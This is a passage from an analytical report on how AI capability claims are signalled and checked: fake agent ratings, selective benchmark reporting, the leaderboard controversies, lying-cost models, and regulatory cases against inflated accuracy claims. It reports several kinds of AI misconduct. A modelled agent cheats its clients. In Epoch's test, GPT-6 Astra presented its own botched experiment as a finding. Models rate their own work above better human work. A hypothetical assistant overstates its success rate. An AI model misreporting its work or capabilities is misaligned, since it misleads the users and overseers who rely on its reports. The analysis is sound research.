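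Making experts liable for solving the problem worked much better. In single-round markets, every client then took part and every problem got solved, although experts still overcharged. Part of this success was built into the experiment, because the liability rule made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved.

### Reputations that sellers can discard or fake

A bad record matters only if the seller can't escape it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that can cheat its clients once and then start again, either under a new name or with a damaged reputation. They find that a good reputation both discourages and encourages cheating. It brings in future business, which the agent would lose by cheating, but it also brings in more money that the agent could take now.

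Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of clients' money a month, earns a 10% fee and could keep 60% by cheating. It would make $100 in an honest month and $600 by cheating, a gain of $500. To deter cheating, the lost future business, the cost of starting again and any forfeited deposit must total more than $500. If a better reputation doubles the money the agent handles, the gain from cheating doubles to $1,000. A deposit that grows with the amount handled can offset this increase, but it also ties up honest agents' money.

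Agents can also invent a good record. The Ethereum-based registry of agent identities and ratings has been live since January 2026. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), most of its registered identities are placeholders rather than working agents, and adding one fake rating costs between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements from three blockchains, where removing ratings from reviewers who appear to be coordinated leaves 16%, 78% and 87% of the rated agents with no ratings.

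Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose basing ratings on payments instead of reviews to make fake ratings expensive. A provider's rating depends on chains of payments that connect it to providers a buyer already trusts, so fake customers who pay only each other don't raise it. In tests based on 66 million real payments, manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent. However, a payment doesn't show that the work was correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organization, which would make it harder to fake a record or escape one.

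### Applying these mechanisms to AI assistants

Ratings and warranties both depend on users noticing failures, but they differ in what else they need.

| | Ratings based on complaints | Warranty backed by a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report failures | enough users to stand out from mistaken complaints | each user who wants compensation |
| Who has to decide whether the work failed | nobody | a referee whom both sides trust |
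| Whether the seller has to keep its identity | yes | no, because it has already paid the deposit |
| Whether it deters cheating on the last sale | no | yes |

Ratings could influence large AI companies because they can't easily discard their names. An anonymous provider of a single agent can start again under a new name, so a deposit is more useful in that case. Even a well-known company's ratings go out of date when it replaces the underlying model.

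Whether users notice failures depends mostly on the task. A programmer finds out quickly that code fails its tests, but a manager may not find out for years that a contract summary was wrong, and by then may blame someone else. For work like contract summaries, few misled users complain or make a warranty claim, so reputation and warranties both fail.

Complaint-based ratings would also have to change to detect inflated capability claims. An honest merchant in Yang and colleagues' market gets only mistaken complaints, but an honest assistant still fails at some tasks. Suppose two assistants each succeed 60% of the time, one advertises 60% and the other 95%, and half of all failures lead to a complaint. Both get complaints on 20% of tasks, so they receive the same penalty. The marketplace would have to compare each assistant's complaint rate with the rate implied by its advertised success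 rate, which is 20% for the first and 2.5% for the second. Then only the second would lose reputation, because it gets more complaints than its claim implies.

A warranty that pays for each failure avoids this calculation, because an assistant that fails more often automatically costs its provider more. But someone has to decide what counts as a failure. In the simulated market, the software could do this perfectly because it had access to every product's true quality. With real assistants, users could demand compensation for good work, and providers could blame failures on unclear instructions. A warranty is therefore easiest to offer when both sides agree on a test before the work begins, as they often can in programming.

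## Developers' published benchmark scores: selective disclosure under competition

The merchants in the simulated markets invented features for their products. An AI developer that invents a benchmark score runs a bigger risk, because outsiders who can use the model can often repeat the test. But the developer still decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish. These decisions can give users too high an opinion of an assistant even when every number is true.

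### How true numbers can mislead

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a new model, shows many of these decisions, including how many attempts to count. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI published all four figures. A developer that published only the four-attempt figures would also be telling the truth, but a user who can't tell which of four answers is right can expect only the one-attempt success rate.

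She can't work out that rate from the four-attempt score either. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would solve 96% of tasks within four attempts. It solved far fewer because it tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

Developers also choose which tools and settings to allow. For each test, OpenAI reports the model's highest score at any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. If the best setting varies by test, a user who picks one setting for all her work won't match all of those scores.

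A developer that compares its model with rivals' models also has to choose the test settings for their scores. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI used Claude's scores under the official settings rather than with the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's own report. For BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI used Claude scores that reflected three test changes described in Anthropic's report. Either practice is defensible, and OpenAI explained both in footnotes. But a developer that always picked the version less favorable to its rivals could make its own model look better without publishing any false scores.

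### The best of ten variants

Developers usually build several versions of a model before they release one. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants, tests each once and publishes the best result. Each score is the true level plus some luck, which follows a bell curve. Each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true level, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. The published score is therefore more than 1.5 standard deviations too high about half the time, and it is 1.54 too high on average.

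The table applies this to a 100-question test on which every variant has a true success rate of 60%. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, if luck is independent across questions and variants.

| Variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true level | Expected best score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 64.1% |
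| 10 | 1.54 | 67.5% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 69.8% |

Longer tests leave less room for luck. With 500 questions, the best of ten would be only 3.4 points too high.

Variants usually differ in quality, so developers also have an honest reason to pick the one with the highest score. If the true differences between variants are as large as the differences due to luck, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. The developer is right to release that variant, but its published score is still too high by about 1.1 standard deviations of luck.

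A user who knew how many variants the developer had tested could allow for this selection, but users of AI assistants are rarely told the number. Even when receivers in the urn experiment knew how many balls the sender had drawn, they allowed for only part of the selection. The distortion would cancel out if every developer tested the same number of variants, but otherwise it can reverse a ranking. If one developer publishes the best of ten scores and its rival tests once, the first will come out ahead about two thirds of the time even when its model is one standard deviation worse.

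### Leaderboards and FrontierMath in 2025

This kind of selection became a public controversy in 2025 over a leaderboard called Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors typed a request, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site turned the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they disclosed that Cohere had submitted its own models.

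In simulations by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of ten variants raised the rating by about 100 points. If each variant received 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard deviation from luck would be about 6 points, so luck would add only about 10 points to the best of ten. The rest of the gain has to come from variants that voters really prefer.

A model can learn to please a leaderboard's voters without getting better at other work. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them.

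The variant that voters rate may also differ from the one customers get. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for what it called an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. The version it released for download was different and ranked much lower when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the submitted variant to appeal to human voters. Meta's label was accurate, but readers could easily have missed what it meant.

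LMArena also denied that private testing was unfair, saying that all developers were welcome to submit variants and that one developer's choice to test more didn't mean others were treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about scores. Even if every developer can pick its best variant, users still see selected scores, although new votes on the released model should gradually remove the part due to luck. Singh and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons to test privately before a release. They wanted the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three.

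The other well-known dispute concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them. Epoch AI, the research organization that created the test, tried the o3 that OpenAI released the following April, and it solved about 10%. Both figures could be correct. OpenAI may have used more computing power and different software around the model, the released o3 differed from the one announced in December, and Epoch had used a newer set of problems. Still, a customer who relied on the first figure would have expected far too much from the released model.

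### Developers' scores and independent results in late 2026

A developer's score can be usefully compared with an outside result only if both come from the same test under the same settings, and such pairs are hard to find. One pair comes from the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. OpenAI gives Astra's score as 67.0, and *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the software company Arbisoft, gives 67. But the agreement proves little, because OpenAI was probably quoting Artificial Analysis's figure.

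OpenAI left Claude Fable 5.1's score on this index blank. According to Arbisoft, it was 70, three points above Astra's. The omission may be innocent, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only two days before Astra. OpenAI did show Astra trailing another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which it listed at 68.1.

Excluding alignment tests, OpenAI published 34 scores for Astra and gave a Fable 5.1 score next to 16 of them. Astra was ahead on 14. OpenAI may have favored tests that Astra won, or Astra may be better at most things. OpenAI did publish two comparisons that Astra lost, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (57.2% to Fable 5.1's 65.0%), and on Artificial Analysis's general index (61.2 to 65.7).

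OpenAI worded the announcement less carefully than it reported the numbers, calling Astra "the best model for software engineering to date." Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks it down by subject. Astra had the highest overall score, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. OpenAI's own coding results were also mixed.

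| | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.7% (Opus 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | 57.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Opus 5) |
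| Epoch AI's software engineering index | 164 | 167 (Fable 5.1) |

Most of these gaps are too small to support a strong claim about which model is better. One of Astra's clearest wins is on a test that OpenAI wrote and outsiders can't repeat.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities, with error rates of 4.2% and 12.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark. The announcement gives no scores for rivals. The improvement may well be real, but because the benchmark is internal, users have to take OpenAI's word for it.

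OpenAI also changed two settings for the most dramatic result in the announcement. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar interactive games, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI disclosed the changes in a footnote and said that they better matched real use and did not specifically target the test. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, accepts that such settings can be fair if the finished product uses them, but objects that the older models in the chart ran under less favorable conditions. Some of the 92-point jump from Sol to Astra may therefore come from the settings, though how much can't be determined from the published figures.

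Test settings can also explain disagreements between independent testers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two outside comparisons that reached opposite conclusions about which model costs less to use. The answer depended on the prompts, the reasoning effort, the software running the model, and how much earlier text the model could reuse at a lower price.

Independent testers also choose what to measure. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. It deliberately omits government and real estate. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19, so a model that solves half of them could easily score 11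 points too high or too low by luck. The overall ranking is more reliable than the result for any one field, though a different choice of fields might have produced a different winner.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Even a fair benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well an assistant will do a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They listed what they would require of an employee on each task and calculated the share of requirements each model met. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

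Hong and colleagues stress that a 65% score is still a failed task, since they would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one case, Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human evaluator could make the same mistake and unintentionally publish a score that understates a rival's ability.

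Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met the contractor standard when analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to rely on an assistant's opinion of itself.

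OpenAI had promoted GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the six, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards." Epoch's results don't prove this false, because OpenAI named no particular standard and Epoch tested only against its own, which may be stricter or looser than a law firm's or an accountant's. OpenAI's claim is vague, like that of Grossman's ulcer doctor, while Epoch graded against a list of requirements that someone else could apply.

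The Epoch figures are biased in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks that models have mastered makes sense if the aim is to track what they still can't do, but it lowers the average score, so the October leaders' 65% understates how much of Epoch's work they could handle.

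Results from paid freelance work also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI work with a professional's on real projects in fields such as architecture and video. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent's figure was 2.5% when the test began, so models are improving quickly at freelance work too.

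Hong and colleagues give reasons for the gap that don't involve cheating. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models rather than to compare models with people. Developers also sometimes train models for the test, as students prepare for an entrance exam.

### When a developer would rather look weak

Developers usually gain from a high score, but a rule that restricts powerful models would give them a reason to want a low one. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Companies would promise not to go below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's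 chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

One of Kaplan's objections is that the loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

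| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A company could therefore stay within the limit, report its loss truthfully and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

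A company could also make the loss figure itself look worse. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan argues that changes to training could raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost to the company. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes a similar point using a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, but could still do most work well.

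In the Confidence Game, an assistant had a reason to look incapable only if users took its reports to mean the opposite. A limit on capability would give a developer that reason even if everyone read its reports correctly. The company might then want to show customers a high score and regulators a low one. Kaplan suggests tracking several measures at once, including overall capability after training, and having outside auditors check them, which would make it harder to look strong to one group and weak to the other.

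Kaplan's figures also allow a small check on whether Anthropic understated what its rival's models could do, and they show no sign that it did. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1. Anthropic's internal figures are almost the same for o1 and about two points higher for o3. The scales aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic added private benchmarks to its version, as the notes in *Epoch AI* explain.

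### What developers leave out

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

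The fall in the average score overstates how much disclosure has declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) tightened the criteria for several indicators, added others, and scored four companies for the first time, all of which finished in the bottom half. These changes would have lowered the average even if no company had become more secretive. The index also covers much more than capability, so a company could publish every benchmark result it has and still score badly.

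Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports for the index, including Google, OpenAI and IBM. The researchers had to write the reports for the other six, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a similar survey by academic researchers, covered 30 agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf. The developers of 25 of them had published no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. A developer may have run such tests and withheld the results or, as in Dye's model, have nothing to disclose.

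Developers sometimes stop reporting a benchmark because it is no longer useful. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. Users would therefore be wrong to treat a new model's missing MMLU score as a bad sign. They can draw that conclusion from a missing score only if they know which tests a developer would be expected to report.

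When a company withholds a number, outsiders don't always assume the lowest value, and they can even overestimate it. According to Faisal, Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with much less computing power than outsiders had assumed. This example is indirect, because computing power is an input and not a capability.

Competition seems to encourage developers to publish scores that customers can compare. OpenAI listed its rivals' results next to its own, including some that were better. But competition also makes some facts more damaging for developers to share. When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss, he acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Verrecchia (1983) described this kind of harm as a proprietary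 cost.

Anthropic published its own loss curve within weeks. That looks like unraveling, and at least one commentator had praised OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic did. But both companies were also trying to influence how the industry would limit AI development, so the exchange may have had little to do with winning customers. The two curves also don't show which company is ahead, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

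## Legal penalties for false performance claims

A developer that publishes only its best scores withholds information without lying. If it publishes a false score, a regulator may fine it, or a customer or investor may sue. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this situation, in which senders can lie but face larger penalties for bigger lies.

### How far providers exaggerate when lying is costly

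Suppose an assistant's success rate θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its provider knows θ and claims a rate of m. In a simplified version of Kartik's main example, the provider's payoff is

(the rate users infer) − k(m − θ)².

The constant k is the severity of the penalty. If k is 5, overstating the rate by 10 percentage points is as bad for the provider as losing 5 points of users' esteem, and overstating it by 20 points is as bad as losing 20.

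The provider of the weakest assistant tells the truth, because users will recognize it as the worst and a lie would only bring a penalty. The provider just above it has to exaggerate a little. Small lies cost almost nothing, so if it told the truth, weaker providers would copy its claim. Each provider further up exaggerates to stay ahead of those below. The exaggeration levels off at 1/(2k), where one more point on the claim costs exactly the point of esteem it gains. For a claim of m below 100%, the exaggeration is

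(1 − e^(−2km)) / (2k).

| True success rate | Claim when k = 5 | What users infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% |
| 20% | 29% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% |

Inflated claims can still be informative, because users who know the formula can subtract the exaggeration. The providers would all save money if they stopped exaggerating together, but each would lose by stopping alone. If the provider of the 60% assistant claimed 60%, users would take its rate to be 50%, and the provider would lose 10 points of esteem to avoid a penalty worth 5 points.

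The last row differs because nobody can claim more than 100%. If a provider with a rate of 84% claims 94%, it gains 84 points of esteem and loses 5 for lying, which leaves 79. If it claims 100%, as every better provider does, users infer the group's average of 92%, so it gains 92 points and loses 13 for the bigger lie, which also leaves 79. Providers above 84% therefore all claim 100%, and users can't tell them apart.

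| k | Penalty for overstating by 20 points | Providers that claim 100% | What users infer from "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | all of them | 50% |
| 1 | 4 points | those above 30% | 65% |
| 5 | 20 points | those above 84% | 92% |
| 25 | 100 points | those above 97% | 98% |

A weak penalty therefore leaves users no better informed than cheap talk does. The effect of a penalty also depends on whether quality has an upper limit. Kartik et al. (2007) found that when there is no limit, even a tiny cost of lying can be enough to make every sender's claim reveal their true quality.

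Users can correct for exaggeration only if they know what penalty a provider faces. If k is the severity of the penalty, a claim of 60% implies a true rate of 58% when k is 25, 50% when k is 5, and 25% when k is 1. A large company with assets to lose and an anonymous seller of a single agent may face very different penalties for the same claim.

### Workado's 98% and Pieces' one in 100,000

Workado sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text, claiming over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, disputed that claim in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). According to the FTC, the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing content. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right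 about 53% of the time.

The FTC also alleged that Workado had no reliable evidence for the 98% accuracy claim when it made it. That is a violation in itself, so the FTC didn't have to establish the tool's true overall accuracy. A company that advertised its assistant's untested estimate of its own success rate would run the same risk, even if the company believed the number.

Workado settled with the FTC under an order that bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement and report on its compliance. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The commissioners approved the final order 3–0 on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Most of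 its terms last 20 years. The law firm Benesch notes that Workado paid no penalty, although breaking an FTC order can lead to fines.

The second case concerned Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In a press release announcing a settlement in September 2024, the Texas Attorney General called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" but gave no rate of his own.

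Under the settlement, Pieces must define any metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and risks. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that the company paid nothing and the agreement lasts five years, so it should expire in 2029. The attorney general could end it after one year at Pieces's request. Pieces denies any wrongdoing, insists that its rate was accurate and points out that the industry has no standard way to classify such errors.

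The two claims differ greatly in how easily an outsider could check them. A company can make a claim harder to disprove by making it more extreme. Twenty suitable texts would usually be enough to distinguish a detector that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 53% of the time. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, qualified reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. Both sides would also have to agree on what "severe" means.

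### How large the penalties are, and how likely

In practice, k depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). If the state had counted one violation per hospital, the maximum for four hospitals would have been $40,000, though it could have counted violations differently.

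The FTC has obtained much larger judgments over promises of income. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses and allegedly made false claims about what buyers would earn. FBA Machine, which promised income from AI-run online stores, agreed to a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because it couldn't pay. These buyers could show how much money they had lost, while the harm from relying too heavily on a text detector is harder to express in dollars.

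Inventing a capability altogether has drawn smaller penalties. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold advertisers a service that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations through people's smart devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to any conversations and consisted of resold email lists.

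Counts of FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing vary widely. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities in 2025. DLA Piper (2026), apparently using a narrower definition, counts three cases between April 2025 and early 2026. Both counts are very small relative to the number of companies advertising AI. Fleischaker also notes that many recent cases involved claims made to other businesses, and that the FTC has charged suppliers who gave resellers deceptive marketing material. An AI provider could therefore be liable for giving resellers a false success rate, even if only the resellers repeat it to customers.

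### Rivals and investors as enforcers

Competitors can add to the risk because they have the skill to test a claim and a reason to expose a false one. In the United States, they can sue for false advertising or complain to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers use them. Fleischaker lists three recurring problems in the division's AI cases: companies advertised features they hadn't released, showed demonstrations that the product couldn't consistently match, or based productivity claims on users' impressions.

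The division found an example of the last problem in 2025, when it reviewed Microsoft's Copilot assistant on its own initiative. Microsoft had advertised that 67 to 75% of users said they were more productive. The division concluded that the survey behind the claim showed that users felt more productive, not that their measured productivity had increased. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

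Investors can also sue a company that misleads them about something that matters to the value of its shares. *Agent Washing*, by law firm partners Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, applies this to companies that call ordinary automation an "agent" or overstate how independently an agent works. It argues that specific statements are riskier than vague ones. "Assists with analysis" is hard to disprove, but plaintiffs can compare "reviews contracts" with the agent's failure rate and the amount of human help it needs. If the company later admits to technical limits, plaintiffs can cite the admission as evidence that its earlier statements were false.

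Securities law also covers some omissions. A company that advertises an agent's productivity but doesn't mention that a person must approve every step may mislead investors even if everything it says is true. This could make some selective reporting risky for publicly traded developers, but it protects users only indirectly. An error that ruins one customer's contract may be too small to matter to shareholders.

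### Percentages, praise and improvised answers

A performance claim is easiest to punish when it states a percentage, the task and the method of measurement. A court can then check whether the evidence supports a claim such as "98% accurate" on a described set of texts. Vague praise is much safer for the seller because US courts generally treat boasts such as "the best" as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on.

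A model's improvised answer about itself is harder to classify. Suppose an assistant tells a user that it gets 95% of contract summaries right, when the true rate is 60%. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, aimed mainly at companies that secretly steer answers for ideological reasons. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, wrong answers caused by a model's technical limits don't break the law by themselves. But according to DiResta, a company may still deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely its system is to be wrong.

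The 95% figure is both a wrong answer caused by the model's limits and a statement about how likely the system is to be wrong. The provider would have a better defense if it had published the true rate prominently and the model had simply made a mistake. Its position would be much worse if it had trained the model to sound confident to win more work, since that would be a deliberate design choice. The proposal creates no new legal duties and doesn't settle the question.

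Companies can't always avoid liability for what their chatbots say. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The chatbot's answer contradicted a written policy on the airline's website, whereas many providers have no measured success rate to compare with an assistant's claims about its own performance.

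### Why penalties may produce vagueness

If only specific claims are risky, sellers have a reason to stop making them. Suppose k is 5 and users take a phrase like "highly capable" to mean average quality, 50%. If a provider with a rate of 30% states a number, users will infer 30%. It does better by using the phrase instead, and so does every other provider below 50%. With no penalty, these providers would have claimed 100%. The penalty eliminates their false numbers, but users still overrate their assistants by 25 points on average.

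Kartik extends his model to vague statements and silence, and shows that, whatever the penalty, neither helps a sender if receivers assume the lowest quality the statement allows. But participants in the secret-number game guessed too high when senders stayed silent, and buyers who similarly overestimate quality when they read vague praise will reward sellers for using it.

Honest sellers may also say nothing about performance if proving a true claim is expensive. A provider under an order like Workado's has to test its product and keep records before it can advertise even a correct number. Kartik points out that when a truthful claim costs more than silence, his model becomes similar to those with a disclosure cost, in which weaker senders don't disclose. Requiring evidence for every claim makes published numbers more accurate, as a higher fine for lying would, but also rarer, because it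 raises the cost of making a true claim.

Pieces maintains that the error rate it published was accurate. Even if it was, the company could have avoided the investigation by publishing no rate. The settlement partly guards against that by requiring Pieces to tell customers about known limitations whether or not it advertises a number.

### Compulsory accuracy figures in the EU

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use (Article 15). The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the accuracy a user can expect (Article 13). Providers have to test these systems, so they can't avoid the duty by choosing not to measure accuracy. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for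 a large company.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. An assistant that summarizes contracts for a business would usually not be high-risk. The Act sets no general minimum accuracy and gives providers considerable freedom in choosing metrics, so a provider could pick one that makes its system look better than it is.

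As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026 and to regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Under that timetable, an employer buying software to screen applicants might have to wait until December 2027 for a legally required accuracy figure.

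## Ways to verify a capability claim: trial tasks, independent tests and cryptographic proof

An employer who receives a legally required accuracy figure still has to decide whether to believe it. Mittal, who compared agent directories to a lemons market, proposes software called the Trust Layer that would let buyers check such claims before relying on them. It would sit between an agent looking for help (the caller) and the protocols that agent uses to reach others.

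### Claims with evidence and an expiry date

Under this proposal, a provider would state how well it performs each skill it lists and give evidence. In Mittal's example, a provider that summarizes indemnification clauses would claim a success rate of about 91% and name the benchmark behind the figure, with its size and date. It would also warn that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), identify the version of the underlying model, and let the claim expire after 30 days. The evidence matters most, because anyone can write "91%" but a weak provider can't easily support it with a test that others can repeat.

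The caller can test a capability claim by setting a trial task whose answer it already knows. Good trial tasks take a lot of work to write, so an independent party could instead test the agent once and sign a statement of the result (an attestation). Mittal wants the signer to act as a notary rather than a judge, publishing the benchmark, the random settings and the full transcript in a public log so that anyone could repeat the test and expose a false result. The signer could also post a deposit and forfeit it if a repeat test showed that the result was inflated.

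Evidence about a model's capabilities would no longer count once a new version replaced it. But a provider that quietly switches to a cheaper model has no reason to announce the change, so callers would have to notice it in their own results.

### Passing 17 of 20 trial tasks

Suppose a provider claims that its agent has a 90% success rate, and the caller requires the agent to pass 17 of 20 trial tasks. Requiring 18 would reject about a third of agents whose true success rate is 90%. The table shows how often agents with different true success rates would pass this trial and a longer one with the same 85% pass mark, assuming their errors are independent.

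| True success rate | Passes at least 17 of 20 | Passes at least 85 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | almost never |
| 70% | 11% | less than 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 13% |
| 90% | 87% | 96% |

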